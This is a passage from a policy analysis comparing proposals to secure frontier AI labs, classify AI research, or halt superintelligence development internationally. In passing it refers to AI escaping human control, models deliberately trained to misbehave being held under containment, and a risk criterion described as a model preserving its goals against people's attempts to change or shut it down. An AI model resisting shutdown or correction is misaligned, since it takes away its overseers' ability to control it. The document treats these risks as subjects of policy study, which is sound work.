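For these reasons the Harrises doubt that anyone can bring an existing data center up to SL5, RAND's highest level. A former Mossad hacker told them that even people who had read RAND's report and understood cybersecurity underestimated the difficulty. One security expert thought SL4 alone would take 18 months to two years and a very large investment. The brothers therefore wanted construction of a secure site to begin within months.

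### How the project would work

The Harrises asked officials in dozens of departments and agencies who should own the project, and settled on the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, large infrastructure, security and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The NSA, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command and the Pentagon research agency DARPA would support it.

Most of the energy, defense and security specialists they interviewed, including some in government, doubted that the government could run the project day to day. The specialists thought AI changed too fast and agencies couldn't commit people and money quickly enough. The Energy Department would therefore supervise the project from a distance, except for security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command, which it would watch closely. The AI companies would do the technical work in partnership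 with the government.

That work would move to new sites far from cities, perhaps in the middle of the country, because a spy in a city can hide a laser microphone or other listening device among ordinary businesses. The Harrises admit that some researchers would refuse to leave San Francisco and live under surveillance. They expect many of the best to go anyway, because those researchers see superintelligence as a calling and would hate to be left behind.

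Everyone the brothers asked agreed that a data center of this size would use too much electricity to hide. They think developers could quickly set up 3 to 5 gigawatts of gas turbines, enough to power two to three million homes, if the government waived environmental rules. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which hid entire towns, this project could hide only what went on inside its buildings.

The most unusual part of the design is how staff would be vetted. The Harrises consider the government's Top Secret process too slow and not thorough enough. An investigator may miss a criminal record in another county, for example, and doesn't use advertising data from phones or records from the dark web. The brothers would have private companies do the checks, and the president would issue an executive order recognizing the results. The order would also let labs hire and fire people based on the checks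 without facing wrongful dismissal lawsuits. The brothers think such an order is "probably doable" but don't explain its legal basis.

They also do not specify how much of the research would be classified. For private vetting to be enough to join the project, the government would have to accept it in place of a security clearance or keep the research formally unclassified.

Foreign researchers pose a harder problem. A senior researcher told the Harrises that well over half of the researchers at the leading labs were born abroad, and that a fairly large share were Chinese nationals. The Harrises want to expand the Limited Access Authorization program, which helps the national laboratories hire foreigners. They also want close checks on everyone's relatives and travel, continuous monitoring, and inspection of personal phones and laptops. Former intelligence officers told them that China pressures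 people of Chinese origin, including some US citizens, by threatening their relatives or property in China. The Harrises praise Chinese researchers' contributions to American AI, and expect constitutional obstacles and some loss of talent. A system that treats family in China as a risk would still affect those researchers most.

The brothers recommend measures for the existing labs that would not require a project. The NSA would work directly with every leading lab on its security and, alongside private specialists, test it with attempted break-ins. Agencies would regularly brief the labs on threats and declassify useful intelligence faster. The government might also subsidize tools that make very secure research less tedious. The Harrises think falling behind China because of clumsy security rules would be just as bad as falling behind because of theft.

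The brothers acknowledge that preventing leaks would mean letting only a few people know about the project's main decisions, and that those few would then control what might be the most powerful technology ever built. They want several leaders to approve major decisions, and they call for oversight staff who talk directly to researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and the power to halt development after a serious breach or if the technology looked too difficult to control. Their proposals are partly modeled on the command of nuclear weapons. They leave some questions to the project's designers, including how many people would have to approve a decision and how elected officials would supervise work they could know little about.

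### What it would cost

The Harrises based their cost estimate on the $300 billion they expected the big cloud companies to spend on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI. That sum equaled almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. With security, control and oversight added, they thought the project would cost "significantly more than that per year".

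This is a loose estimate. It is based on the spending of several competing companies, part of it unrelated to AI, and a single project wouldn't need to duplicate all of that. But the big technology companies planned to spend more than twice the $300 billion in 2026, so the same method would now give a much higher figure.

Since Congress would be unlikely to pay so much, the brothers want private investors to keep funding better models. The project would sell access to any model it judged safe to sell, and the investors would receive the profits. The government would pay for security, control research and oversight, which the brothers think the market neglects. Congress would let the project carry unspent money over to the next year so that a budget dispute couldn't freeze the work. Selling access would give the project a commercial reason to release models, whereas Aschenbrenner expected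 strict security to end sales of the most advanced ones. It would also expose the released models to distillation.

### How far readers can trust the evidence

Readers can check some of what the Harrises report, such as the prosecution of the Google engineer and DeepSeek's published techniques. But the most serious claims rest on unnamed sources. A former OpenAI researcher, for instance, described one flaw that gave users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights off its servers unnoticed. The researcher said that managers knew about the flaws for months without fixing them. The researcher didn't know whether anyone had fixed them since. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that it was "not entirely clear" what the claims referred to, that they seemed outdated, and that a board committee oversaw a rigorous security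 program. OpenAI did not deny that the flaws had existed, and outsiders can't verify whether they did.

Some stories passed through several people before they reached the Harrises. In one, a power cut at a Berkeley dormitory caused panic among Chinese students, who supposedly had to check in with handlers at set times or their families would be punished. The dormitory's resident assistant told counterintelligence staff, and a former security official told the brothers. Edouard Harris had earlier told The Washington Times (2024) about a conversation between an AI worker and a lab security official, which he had also heard about through an insider.

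The redactions make checking harder still. The brothers blacked out many passages and randomized the length of the redactions, so readers can't tell how much is missing. There is good reason to hide instructions for a cheap attack on a data center, but the Harrises also blacked out parts of their argument. For example, they consider it plausible that some states can read model weights directly from the faint signals that equipment gives off, while others think such signals carry too little data. The passage before their conclusion is blacked out, leaving only a footnote about a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small model from its power consumption, a much easier task. Several recommendations are blacked out too, including how to delay China's progress and what legal powers to use on researchers who fail vetting, so the public can't judge them.

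One of the warning signs the Harrises suggest would not help. They expect China to withhold parts that American data centers need, and write that longer delivery times would reveal this. They add that buyers would attribute the delays to high demand. High demand does cause delays, so nobody could infer from a longer wait for a transformer that China was withholding parts.

Still, there are reasons to take the testimony seriously. Lab employees can lose their jobs for talking, so anonymity is hard to avoid. The brothers also report disagreement, including from OpenAI employees who had a higher opinion of the company's board. And their contacts seem to have known what was happening inside the labs. In February 2025, insiders at one lab told the brothers that AI wrote as much as half of the lab's code and would write three quarters by the end of the year. By September 2026, Anthropic's model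 Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026).

Other experts agree that security is weak. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already hacked their way to Nvidia's intellectual property and that China's spies were far more capable. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that new AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It also argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, which supports the Harrises' case for new sites.

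The Harrises go further than this agreement about weak security. They advise the government to assume that China already knows every algorithmic secret of every American lab and has passed those secrets to its own companies, though they have no specific information about which companies received them. That assumption is sensible for someone designing a secure building, but it goes well beyond the evidence as a factual claim. If it were true, the remaining gap between Chinese and American models would have to come from chips, data or practical skill, and keeping today's methods secret would achieve nothing, although future methods would still be worth protecting.

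The government is best placed to check. The Harrises say an unredacted version circulated inside the White House in the weeks before publication. The White House did not respond to Perrigo's request for comment.

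## Proposals to confine dangerous research for the sake of safety

Aschenbrenner and the Harris brothers wanted secrecy mainly to keep American AI research from China until the United States had built superintelligence. Other writers want it because they think superintelligence could escape human control and kill everyone, whichever country built it. They want to keep the methods for building it from spreading at all, and some want to stop anyone from using them.

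The best argument for these proposals is that nobody can recall a method once thousands of researchers have read about it. Few people could have guessed in 2017 what the transformer would lead to. If a future paper showed how to train a dangerous model on a few dozen chips, governments might notice the danger only after everyone had the paper. This argument has some force even for people who think the danger is unlikely, because a government that withholds a harmless method can correct the mistake by releasing it later. But since others may make the same discovery independently, most of these proposals would also ban the work itself.

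### The proposals of 2023

Ian Hogarth, an investor with a small stake in Anthropic, made an early proposal of this kind in the Financial Times article *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in April 2023. He described a thought experiment called "The Island", in which experts trying to build "God-like" AI, his term for superintelligence, would work in a single airgapped facility with the best security possible. All other attempts would be illegal, and nothing could be sold "off-island" until it was provably safe. AI for narrow purposes would stay outside, under rules like those for new drugs. Hogarth didn't say where the facility would be or which governments would run it, but he wanted a plan to turn the leading companies into something like Cern, the European particle physics laboratory. Cern is a good precedent for taking the profit motive out of research, but it publishes its results,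 so it is a poor precedent for secrecy. Hogarth also wrote that researchers didn't understand how large models work, so a system might have to stay on the island for a very long time before anyone could prove it safe.

Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in Politico in May 2023, and detailed the plan a week later in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He sorted AI work into three tiers, modeled on the safety levels of biology labs. "Green" work, which covered nearly all existing products, could continue unchanged. For "orange" work, such as training a model slightly stronger than GPT-4, companies would have to disclose their plans confidentially, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. Only "red" work, the largest training runs, would have to move into airgapped data centers owned by the US government, some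 of them top secret. The government would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to take part, and their staff would have clearance for red projects. Academics could study models like GPT-4 at separate test sites. Foreign governments would have no role at first, although Hammond thought an international system might develop from the American one.

Hammond wanted the government to train models far more powerful than companies could afford, including some that might be dangerous and some that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so that researchers could see how such models fail years before they became cheap enough for everyone. He didn't want to slow AI research, and he considered a worldwide crackdown on it implausible. He accepted that the project might produce a superintelligence by accident, and preferred that this happen under controlled conditions. His plan therefore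 depends heavily on containment, because if containment failed, the government would have caused the disaster sooner than the market would have.

The third proposal, made in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would give one international institution a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Outside it, member countries would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), less than a tenth of the computation used to train GPT-4. Cloud companies would enforce the limit, since they already track what their customers run. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to make them safe, and build stronger ones only if it succeeded.

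The facility would be in a neutral place such as Singapore, which is on good terms with both the United States and China. Scientists would work in separate compartments on machines with no internet connection. They would undergo background checks, have their private lives monitored, and could go to prison for revealing secrets. *Taking control* (2023) adds security clearances and regular tests for weaknesses. Any country could join the ban and share in the benefits, starting with results such as new medicines, but only selected experts could see the most advanced research.

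MAGIC would need to vet even its safety research before releasing it, including to member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues give the example of MAGIC finding a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model, which would be easier to understand and control. Anyone outside MAGIC who applied the method to the largest models could make them far more powerful. A safety result can thus be as dangerous to publish as any other, which makes it hard to confine dangerous research while sharing safety research freely.

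Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that such secrecy is possible, since the US military hid the project's nature even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and a similar leak would defeat MAGIC's purpose. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a single institution could slow safety research, and they don't discuss how to persuade governments to agree to the ban.

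### What the 2025 draft agreement would restrict

The most detailed plan came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The halt would last until researchers knew how to control superintelligence, potentially for decades.

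The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, the same limit as MAGIC, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them to monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running nonstop at full speed, they would take about two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

These rules are based on numbers of operations and chips, so they would gradually stop working as methods improved. Scher and colleagues assume that the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year, a rate close to Aschenbrenner's. After four years of unrestricted research, the same 16 chips could train an equivalent of that two-year model in about nine days (730/3^4). Progress can also be sudden. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly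 two years of ordinary progress, and another such jump might come with little warning. A different approach to AI might need very few chips. Scher and colleagues therefore think a limit on computing power would fail without a limit on research, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically reduce the computing power it takes to build
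- ways to train models on scattered computers outside the monitored sites, or to evade the limits on training
- better ways to manufacture AI chips and their parts
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research for particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would stay legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general.

Under the draft, an international Research Controls division, with a representative from every member country, would classify restricted research as "controlled" or "prohibited" and could move the boundary as the field changes. Scientists could continue controlled research if their government monitored it and let the division review it. Nobody could carry out prohibited research, and member countries could not help anyone fund, teach or publish it. The United States and China could each veto the division's decisions.

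An earlier version, *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covered any improvement in the efficiency of developing or using frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The 2025 text covers only work that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. This restricts less research but gives the division more discretion, because nobody knows how far away superintelligence is or which discoveries would lead to it.

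Scher and colleagues' first precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Its "born secret" rule, they argue, shows that a government can restrict a whole subject before anyone has made the discoveries. Because the rule also covers private researchers, an office has to decide day to day which research is restricted. The National Nuclear Security Administration does this for nuclear weapons in the United States, and the Research Controls division would do it for AI. Each country would also set up a secure system for reporting and containing restricted methods that researchers discovered by accident. The Act's fines and prison terms serve as a precedent for penalties.

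Scher and colleagues acknowledge that American courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional. They also write that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. The Act is a better model for the secrecy in Article VIII than for the ban, because it limited who could know about nuclear weapons while the government went on building them. Article VIII's ban would apply to governments too.

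### How this differs from a race

Aschenbrenner's project would exclude China and have American researchers work as fast as they safely could. The draft agreement would instead stop the work and let China verify compliance. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a training run in the monitored range would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, even in an American data center. Each country could also place auditors in organizations such as former AI labs and interview their researchers, so Chinese officials could question former OpenAI staff, perhaps with an American official watching. The Harris brothers, by contrast, wanted close checks on any researcher with relatives in China.

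Scher and colleagues admit that, under their proposal, the United States would give up its lead and inspections might leak sensitive information. They accept this because they think a halt by one country would achieve little. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

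The 2023 proposals lie between these two positions. Like Aschenbrenner, Hammond would have kept rivals out at first and pushed ahead, but mainly to learn about the dangers. MAGIC would admit rivals and continue the work slowly under joint control. If its members stopped cooperating, though, some of them would know how to build what it had been working on, whereas a halt would leave less to steal.

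Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a halt with an American national project of the kind Aschenbrenner describes. They rate the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of war as low under a halt and high under the project. They rate the risk of misuse by groups such as terrorists as low under both, since either would keep dangerous models from spreading. These ratings are judgments, and both authors work at MIRI, which favors a halt. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two plans is about how hard superintelligence would be to control. Someone who expects American researchers to control it has much less reason to stop them, and more reason to worry that China would cheat on a halt.

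### Watching the researchers

The main objection to restricting research is that governments would have to spy on researchers to enforce it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher et al., 2026) lists 28 possible measures. Those for former AI labs include monitoring software on work devices, resident auditors and official review of papers before publication. To find secret projects, governments could use search warrants, polygraphs, sting operations and rewards for informants. Penalties could include prison. Scher and colleagues also suggest that countries consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

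Governments would need to watch people because they couldn't find all the chips. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. That is half the size of the smallest cluster the draft would monitor, and Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster in the world. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and be easier to detect.

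Scher and colleagues answer first that few people would need watching. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and think a few hundred may be critical to frontier work. They would also pay researchers to do something else, as an international center set up in 1994 did with Soviet nuclear scientists. Most people obey the law, and Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls this figure speculative.

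Scher and colleagues also argue that the alternative is worse for freedom. If methods kept improving, home computers could eventually train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor them or give up. At the rate of progress they assume, a home computer could do the work of 16 H100s after about four years. And if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they expect that one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history.

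The point about home computers is stronger because it compares one kind of surveillance with another. The point about concentrated power persuades only people who already expect superintelligence soon. Neither point shows that the monitoring would stay limited. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that verification would use "non-invasive measures", but polygraphs and sting operations are invasive. Scher says some measures on the 2026 list might prove undesirable. Barnett and Scher themselves see a medium risk of a lasting bad regime, such as a global dictatorship, under a halt.

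Waiting would make the monitoring more intrusive. The draft lets people keep using existing models because, as *The Closing Window* (2026) explains, those models are not catastrophically dangerous. If a model were dangerous enough, inspectors would also have to monitor even small clusters that could run it and check what people used it for, including AI research. The leading companies are already working to automate their own researchers' jobs, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect.

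## Proposals to classify what private labs hold

AI companies could also keep their labs, staff and customers while the government decided which of their models and methods had to stay secret. Supporters of this approach think most of the danger lies in a few assets, which the state could guard without owning the companies or stopping their research. Officials also wouldn't have to run AI research day to day, which most of the specialists interviewed by the Harris brothers doubted they could do. Investors would continue to fund the research.

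### Gladstone AI's 2024 action plan

Gladstone AI proposed something close to this in March 2024, a year before its study of a national project. According to Time's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation gave Gladstone a $250,000 contract for a report to help the bureau decide whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the resulting plan, drew on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, AI labs and elsewhere. Mark Beall, who wrote it with the Harris brothers, is a former Defense Department official.

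Gladstone wanted Congress to create a new agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, to license AI development. Developers would need its permission to train or release models above a certain amount of computation, and nobody could train a model above a second, higher limit. In the plan's example, the higher limit was roughly the level of GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*, a long review of the full text, objected that this would take the field backward. He thought a ban could realistically start no lower than 10^27 operations, nearly fifty times the estimate for GPT-4. Gladstone replied that it meant its numbers only to show how an agency could calculate consistent limits, not as recommendations.

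Harris and colleagues also wanted the authorities to consider "urgently" whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly with prison for offenders, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Edouard Harris told Time that publication is also irreversible, so a model that looks safe on release can't be withdrawn if it later proves dangerous.

A second part of the plan would have discouraged developers from publishing model weights even without a ban. Developers would owe the public a legal duty of care that included guarding their weights, and a company that published them could be liable for what others did with the model. A developer could avoid the strictest liability by voluntarily accepting tighter licensing rules, which would also require it to protect the weights. Criminal penalties were reserved for the most brazen or damaging violations.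 Mowshowitz thought prison was reasonable for someone who willfully ignored an order to stop, but he worried that making it a crime to breach "the conditions" was too vague.

Limits on computation gradually become less effective as algorithms become more efficient, a weakness that MIRI's later draft agreement addresses too. The limits would also give researchers a new reason to look for more efficient algorithms. Harris and colleagues therefore suggested that the agency explore blocking the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient. They conceded that this might harm the American AI industry and prove unworkable.

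Their discussion of publication controls mentions FlashAttention, which speeds up the central calculation in a transformer; direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train a model on people's preferences; and AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model work through a long task by itself. None of them came from a leading lab, and university researchers developed the first two. Publication controls would therefore have affected people well beyond a few companies, including some who have no security department and whose careers depend on publishing.

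The plan called for a classified setting only for some safety research with national security implications. Most of its other controls were not classification in the strict sense, since a company could show its weights to any employee, with or without a clearance, and no official would have to mark a document secret. But outsiders would have had no more access to a method that was illegal to publish than to a classified one. The controls would also have applied to whole categories of models and research, including work nobody had done yet, much as the born secret rule does to nuclear weapons information.

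The State Department didn't answer Time's requests for comment, and a notice on the plan's first page says it does not reflect the government's views. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought a ban on large training runs was extremely unlikely without an outside shock. He was more sympathetic to the worry about open weights, but asked whether a ban would just send open developers to Europe. David Bader, who directs a data science institute in New Jersey, saw "a lot of hype" and many real threats in the plan, according to TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024).

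The Harris brothers expected the industry to dislike the ban on open weights. The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models* pointed out that the ban would affect Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 3 and whose head of AI, Yann LeCun, saw open models as important for making AI safer. Meta published the first Llama 3 weights the following month. In July 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government gather more evidence and keep the option of restricting future models.

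Mowshowitz already believed that security at the labs was poor and that they couldn't be sure of controlling their own systems, but he thought the plan wouldn't convince skeptics. On the question of control, he noted, it quoted only three of some 200 people, and he wanted to know what share of the others agreed. The case for limits as low as the ones in Gladstone's example has also weakened since then, because by late 2026 anyone could download models much stronger than GPT-4, and no known catastrophe had followed. Gladstone could fairly answer that it was worried about later models, and that limits should be set before a catastrophe shows where they were needed.

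### Arnold's three tiers

In August 2025 Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, called outright for classification. He had long criticized government secrecy and had written books on the failures of American open-government laws and on whistleblowers. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) was partly a response to the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025, which he thought left the labs exposed to Chinese spies. It also responded to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had proposed a federal law that would make labs disclose their safety evaluations and their plans for reducing risks.

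Arnold values transparency, but he doesn't think it would protect AI labs from foreign spies. Disclosure helps the public judge whether a drug company's product is safe. He considers a lab working toward advanced AGI more like a private nuclear facility or a bioweapons lab, and publishing its safety tests would not keep out a foreign intelligence service. He thinks China could gain "a strategic monopoly on global power" if it built or stole advanced AGI first. He accepts secrecy here because he expects losing that race to do more harm than the secrecy he has documented elsewhere.

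This is a good argument for better security, but it doesn't quite justify classification. The mandatory standards that Mitch and colleagues describe would also make labs more secure, without forbidding them to publish. Arnold's case for going further rests on how badly the labs protect themselves, and much of his evidence comes from Gladstone's 2025 study, which uses unnamed sources.

He doubts that the country needs a full Manhattan Project. Instead he would sort models into three tiers by risk.

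Low-risk models would remain unregulated except for a small amount of public disclosure, perhaps enough for civil society groups to monitor them. Arnold expects this category to cover the vast majority of AI development.

Under Arnold's proposal, developers of intermediate-risk models would face mandatory transparency and safety evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy for particularly sensitive assets, such as weights, new algorithms and new model designs. A company would therefore have to tell the public what its model could do without revealing how it had built it. These duties can conflict, because outside researchers sometimes need the details of a model's training, or the model itself, to check a developer's safety claims. State-enforced secrecy for weights would also prevent companies from releasing open models at this risk level, a consequence Arnold doesn't discuss.

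Arnold would put high-risk models under something close to military rules. Government auditors would inspect the data centers, and a new classification system would treat "models and the methods to build them as state secrets". Staff would need federal vetting and clearances, continuous security training, and programs that teach them to spot colleagues who might be spies. The labs would stay private, and the government would share the cost of security through partnerships with them, which Arnold hopes would make the rules easier for the companies to accept.

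Arnold says none of this is radical, since the United States already takes such precautions with nuclear facilities and cyberweapons. But existing rules don't cover a model that a company trained with its own money, so his top tier would almost certainly need a new statute, and he doesn't say what it should contain. The bill he endorses, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, is a much smaller step that would have the NSA write a security playbook.

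Timing is another difficulty, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, and by then the people who built it know the methods. If officials then decided that the model belonged in the top tier, they would be classifying knowledge that hundreds of uncleared employees already had, some of whom might have moved to other companies. The government could avoid this by classifying methods before anyone used them at full scale, but it would have to guess which methods would matter.

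The burden on companies would depend on how much protection the state demanded. In its 2026 report on algorithmic secrets, RAND found that its lower security levels closely match good industry practice, which most frontier developers may already follow. If officials asked for no more than that at the middle tier, companies might have to change little. But Arnold wants the most sensitive research protected against determined states, which requires the compartments and limits on staff that slow research down.

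### Which tier would Mythos 5 belong in?

Arnold would base the thresholds on factors such as autonomous decision-making, strategic planning, "goal preservation under adversarial conditions" and dual-use potential, meaning people could use the same ability for good or harm. The White House would convene a task force to set the thresholds, including lab executives, independent computer scientists, and security officials from the intelligence agencies, the Defense and Energy Departments and the federal cybersecurity agency. Arnold leaves much for the task force to decide, as the example of Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the most capable models of 2026, shows.

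Dual-use potential is the easiest of the four criteria to judge. Hersman (2026) recounts in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that Anthropic slowed the release of Mythos 5 in the spring because its potential for cyberattacks seemed so hazardous. The model would be high-risk on this criterion alone.

It is harder to tell whether a model's autonomy makes it high-risk, because Arnold doesn't say how long or how consequential a task it must be able to handle. Leading models in 2026 could work through long software tasks alone, making many decisions along the way, but weaker models also make decisions over shorter tasks. Strategic planning is hard to judge for the same reason. A model that plans a large programming project well has some of the ability he has in mind, but planning a military campaign or a way around its developer's controls is a different task.

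Goal preservation is more fundamentally ambiguous. Arnold presumably means that a model keeps its aims when people try to change them or shut it down. But developers also train models to keep refusing dangerous requests when users try to trick them, which also preserves a goal under adversarial conditions. Unless the task force separated the two, a model could move up a tier because its safety training worked.

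Arnold also does not say how to combine the criteria. If any one of them were enough, Mythos 5 would be in the top tier for its hacking ability, and Anthropic would need clearances for the people who work on it. If a model had to meet all four, its tier would depend on tests that the task force had not yet chosen. Mythos 5 might fall into the middle tier, where Anthropic would have to report its safety evaluations but could keep its existing staff.

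Fable 5 is even harder to classify. The America First Policy Institute describes it as a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in areas including cyberattacks, biology and AI research, so it might belong in the middle tier. But if the methods behind Mythos were state secrets, most of those behind Fable would be too, and the engineers who worked on Fable would also need clearances. One dangerous model could thus bring most of a lab's research under the strictest rules. Fable's weights might also need the same protection as those of Mythos if a thief could restore the missing abilities with some extra training.

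In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied the same restriction to both models, telling Anthropic that it could not provide either to foreign persons. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, writes that two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month because of the government. Arnold doesn't say whether a company could keep selling access to a model in his top tier. If it couldn't, moving a popular model into that tier would cut off everyone who relied on it.

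The Trump administration uses a simpler test for its voluntary review of new models. The Center for American Progress describes a covered frontier model as a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. Mythos 5 clearly met that description when it was new. This moving standard makes sense for a review before release, but it would suit classification badly because a model would drop out of the category once better ones appeared, however dangerous it still was. The test's scope is also uncertain because the administration has not published its framework. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unresolved question.

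Gladstone's limits on computation would be easier to apply than either test, because a developer can count operations before training begins. But that count is a poor measure of what a model can do. Arnold's criteria are much closer to what would make a model dangerous, but two honest evaluators could apply them to Mythos 5 and put it in different tiers.

### Licensing models and classifying research

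In their 2025 legal study, Mark and Scher describe separate systems for AI models and research. Models would be licensed, and a developer would need government approval to train one, publish its weights or sell access to it. Mark and Scher compare this to the stages of approval for a new drug, and to nuclear reactors, which need a permit for construction and a license for operation. Research would fall under a classification system. Congress would let certain agencies classify particular kinds of AI research, including work done outside the government, and anyone who published classified research would face much the same consequences as for leaking other classified information.

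Licensing and classification are both meant to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists and other malicious groups, and to avoid handing valuable methods to rival countries. Mark and Scher think licensing alone would leave a gap, because a published method could help someone build a dangerous model without applying for a license. They call both policies sound ways to restrict dangerous AI, but they offer classification as an option for lawmakers and do not specifically endorse giving it priority. They conclude that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", the kind of ban on publishing that courts presume unconstitutional.

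Under Mark and Scher's scheme, researchers could release restricted findings only after the government had declassified them. This would avoid the timing problem in Arnold's plan, since officials could guard a method before anyone had used it to build a dangerous model. But an agency would have to sort through the thousands of AI papers that appear each year to decide which were restricted, and researchers would have to wait for its decision. Mark and Scher worry that administrative procedures may be too slow for such a fast-changing field.

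Classification would also be awkward to enforce. A public trial over a leaked secret can reveal more of it, so agencies often prefer to handle leaks through internal discipline, and prosecutors sometimes drop cases to protect the information. Internal discipline can work on an engineer who needs a clearance to keep a job, but it has little effect on a graduate student who never had a clearance or a researcher who has left the country.

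The evidence that classification would contain AI comes mainly from nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher point out that countries have used these weapons in only one war, and that there are no widely publicized reports of a terrorist or other private group obtaining one. They acknowledge that secrecy may have contributed only indirectly. Nine countries have built nuclear weapons despite the secrecy, and a private group that had the design would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Mark and Scher compare these materials to AI chips, but companies around the world can buy or rent chips.

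## What labs and think tanks asked for in the 2025 AI Action Plan

An executive order in January 2025 required officials to write the AI Action Plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments until March 15, which gave AI companies and policy groups a chance to say what the government should do about lab security. NITRD, a federal program that coordinates computing research, ran the process with the White House and published 10,068 responses.

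Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all wanted more help against foreign spies, and Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted access to classified information. In their security proposals, none of the three companies asked the government to classify the company's own model weights or research. Three think tanks that wrote about lab security took a similar position. Some of the many other respondents may well have wanted more secrecy.

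The government asked for ways to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private companies, which encouraged requests for help over requests for rules. The submissions were also public, so they are better evidence of what each company would defend openly than of what its executives might have accepted in private.

### Classified briefings for Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic (2025) came closest to the language of the secrecy proposals. It expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and wanted the government to treat the technology as "a critical national asset". It argued that the theft of a single frontier model could badly undermine chip export controls, because the thief would have a model built with the computing power that the controls were meant to deny.

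Anthropic wanted "classified and unclassified communication channels" between the labs and the intelligence agencies. The agencies would warn the labs about threats, and the labs would report malicious use of their models, especially by foreigners. The company also asked for faster security clearances "to aid collaboration".

The classified material in these requests belongs to the government. An Anthropic engineer with a clearance could read an intelligence report about a planned break-in, but officials could not use the arrangement to classify Claude's weights. The clearances would go to the people who deal with the agencies, whereas Aschenbrenner and Arnold wanted them for the researchers who build the most advanced models.

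Anthropic asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write physical and computer security standards for the data centers that train and run AI models. The government would encourage companies to meet stricter standards by requiring those standards in its own contracts. NIST would also write standards for confidential computing, which keeps model weights and users' data encrypted even while a chip is processing them. Confidential computing could be especially useful to a company that can't keep its models in an isolated building because it sells access to them.

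Anthropic thought developers should have to test their models if evidence showed that AI posed critical risks to national security. It also recommended "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights", but didn't say which weights it meant. An export restriction limits who abroad may receive the weights, while classification would also limit which of the company's own employees could see them. A rule against sending weights abroad would have little effect on a company that keeps its weights private, but would affect one that publishes them far more.

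Anthropic also asked the Energy Department and the director of national intelligence to study "advanced security requirements that may become appropriate" for models that act with a high degree of independence.

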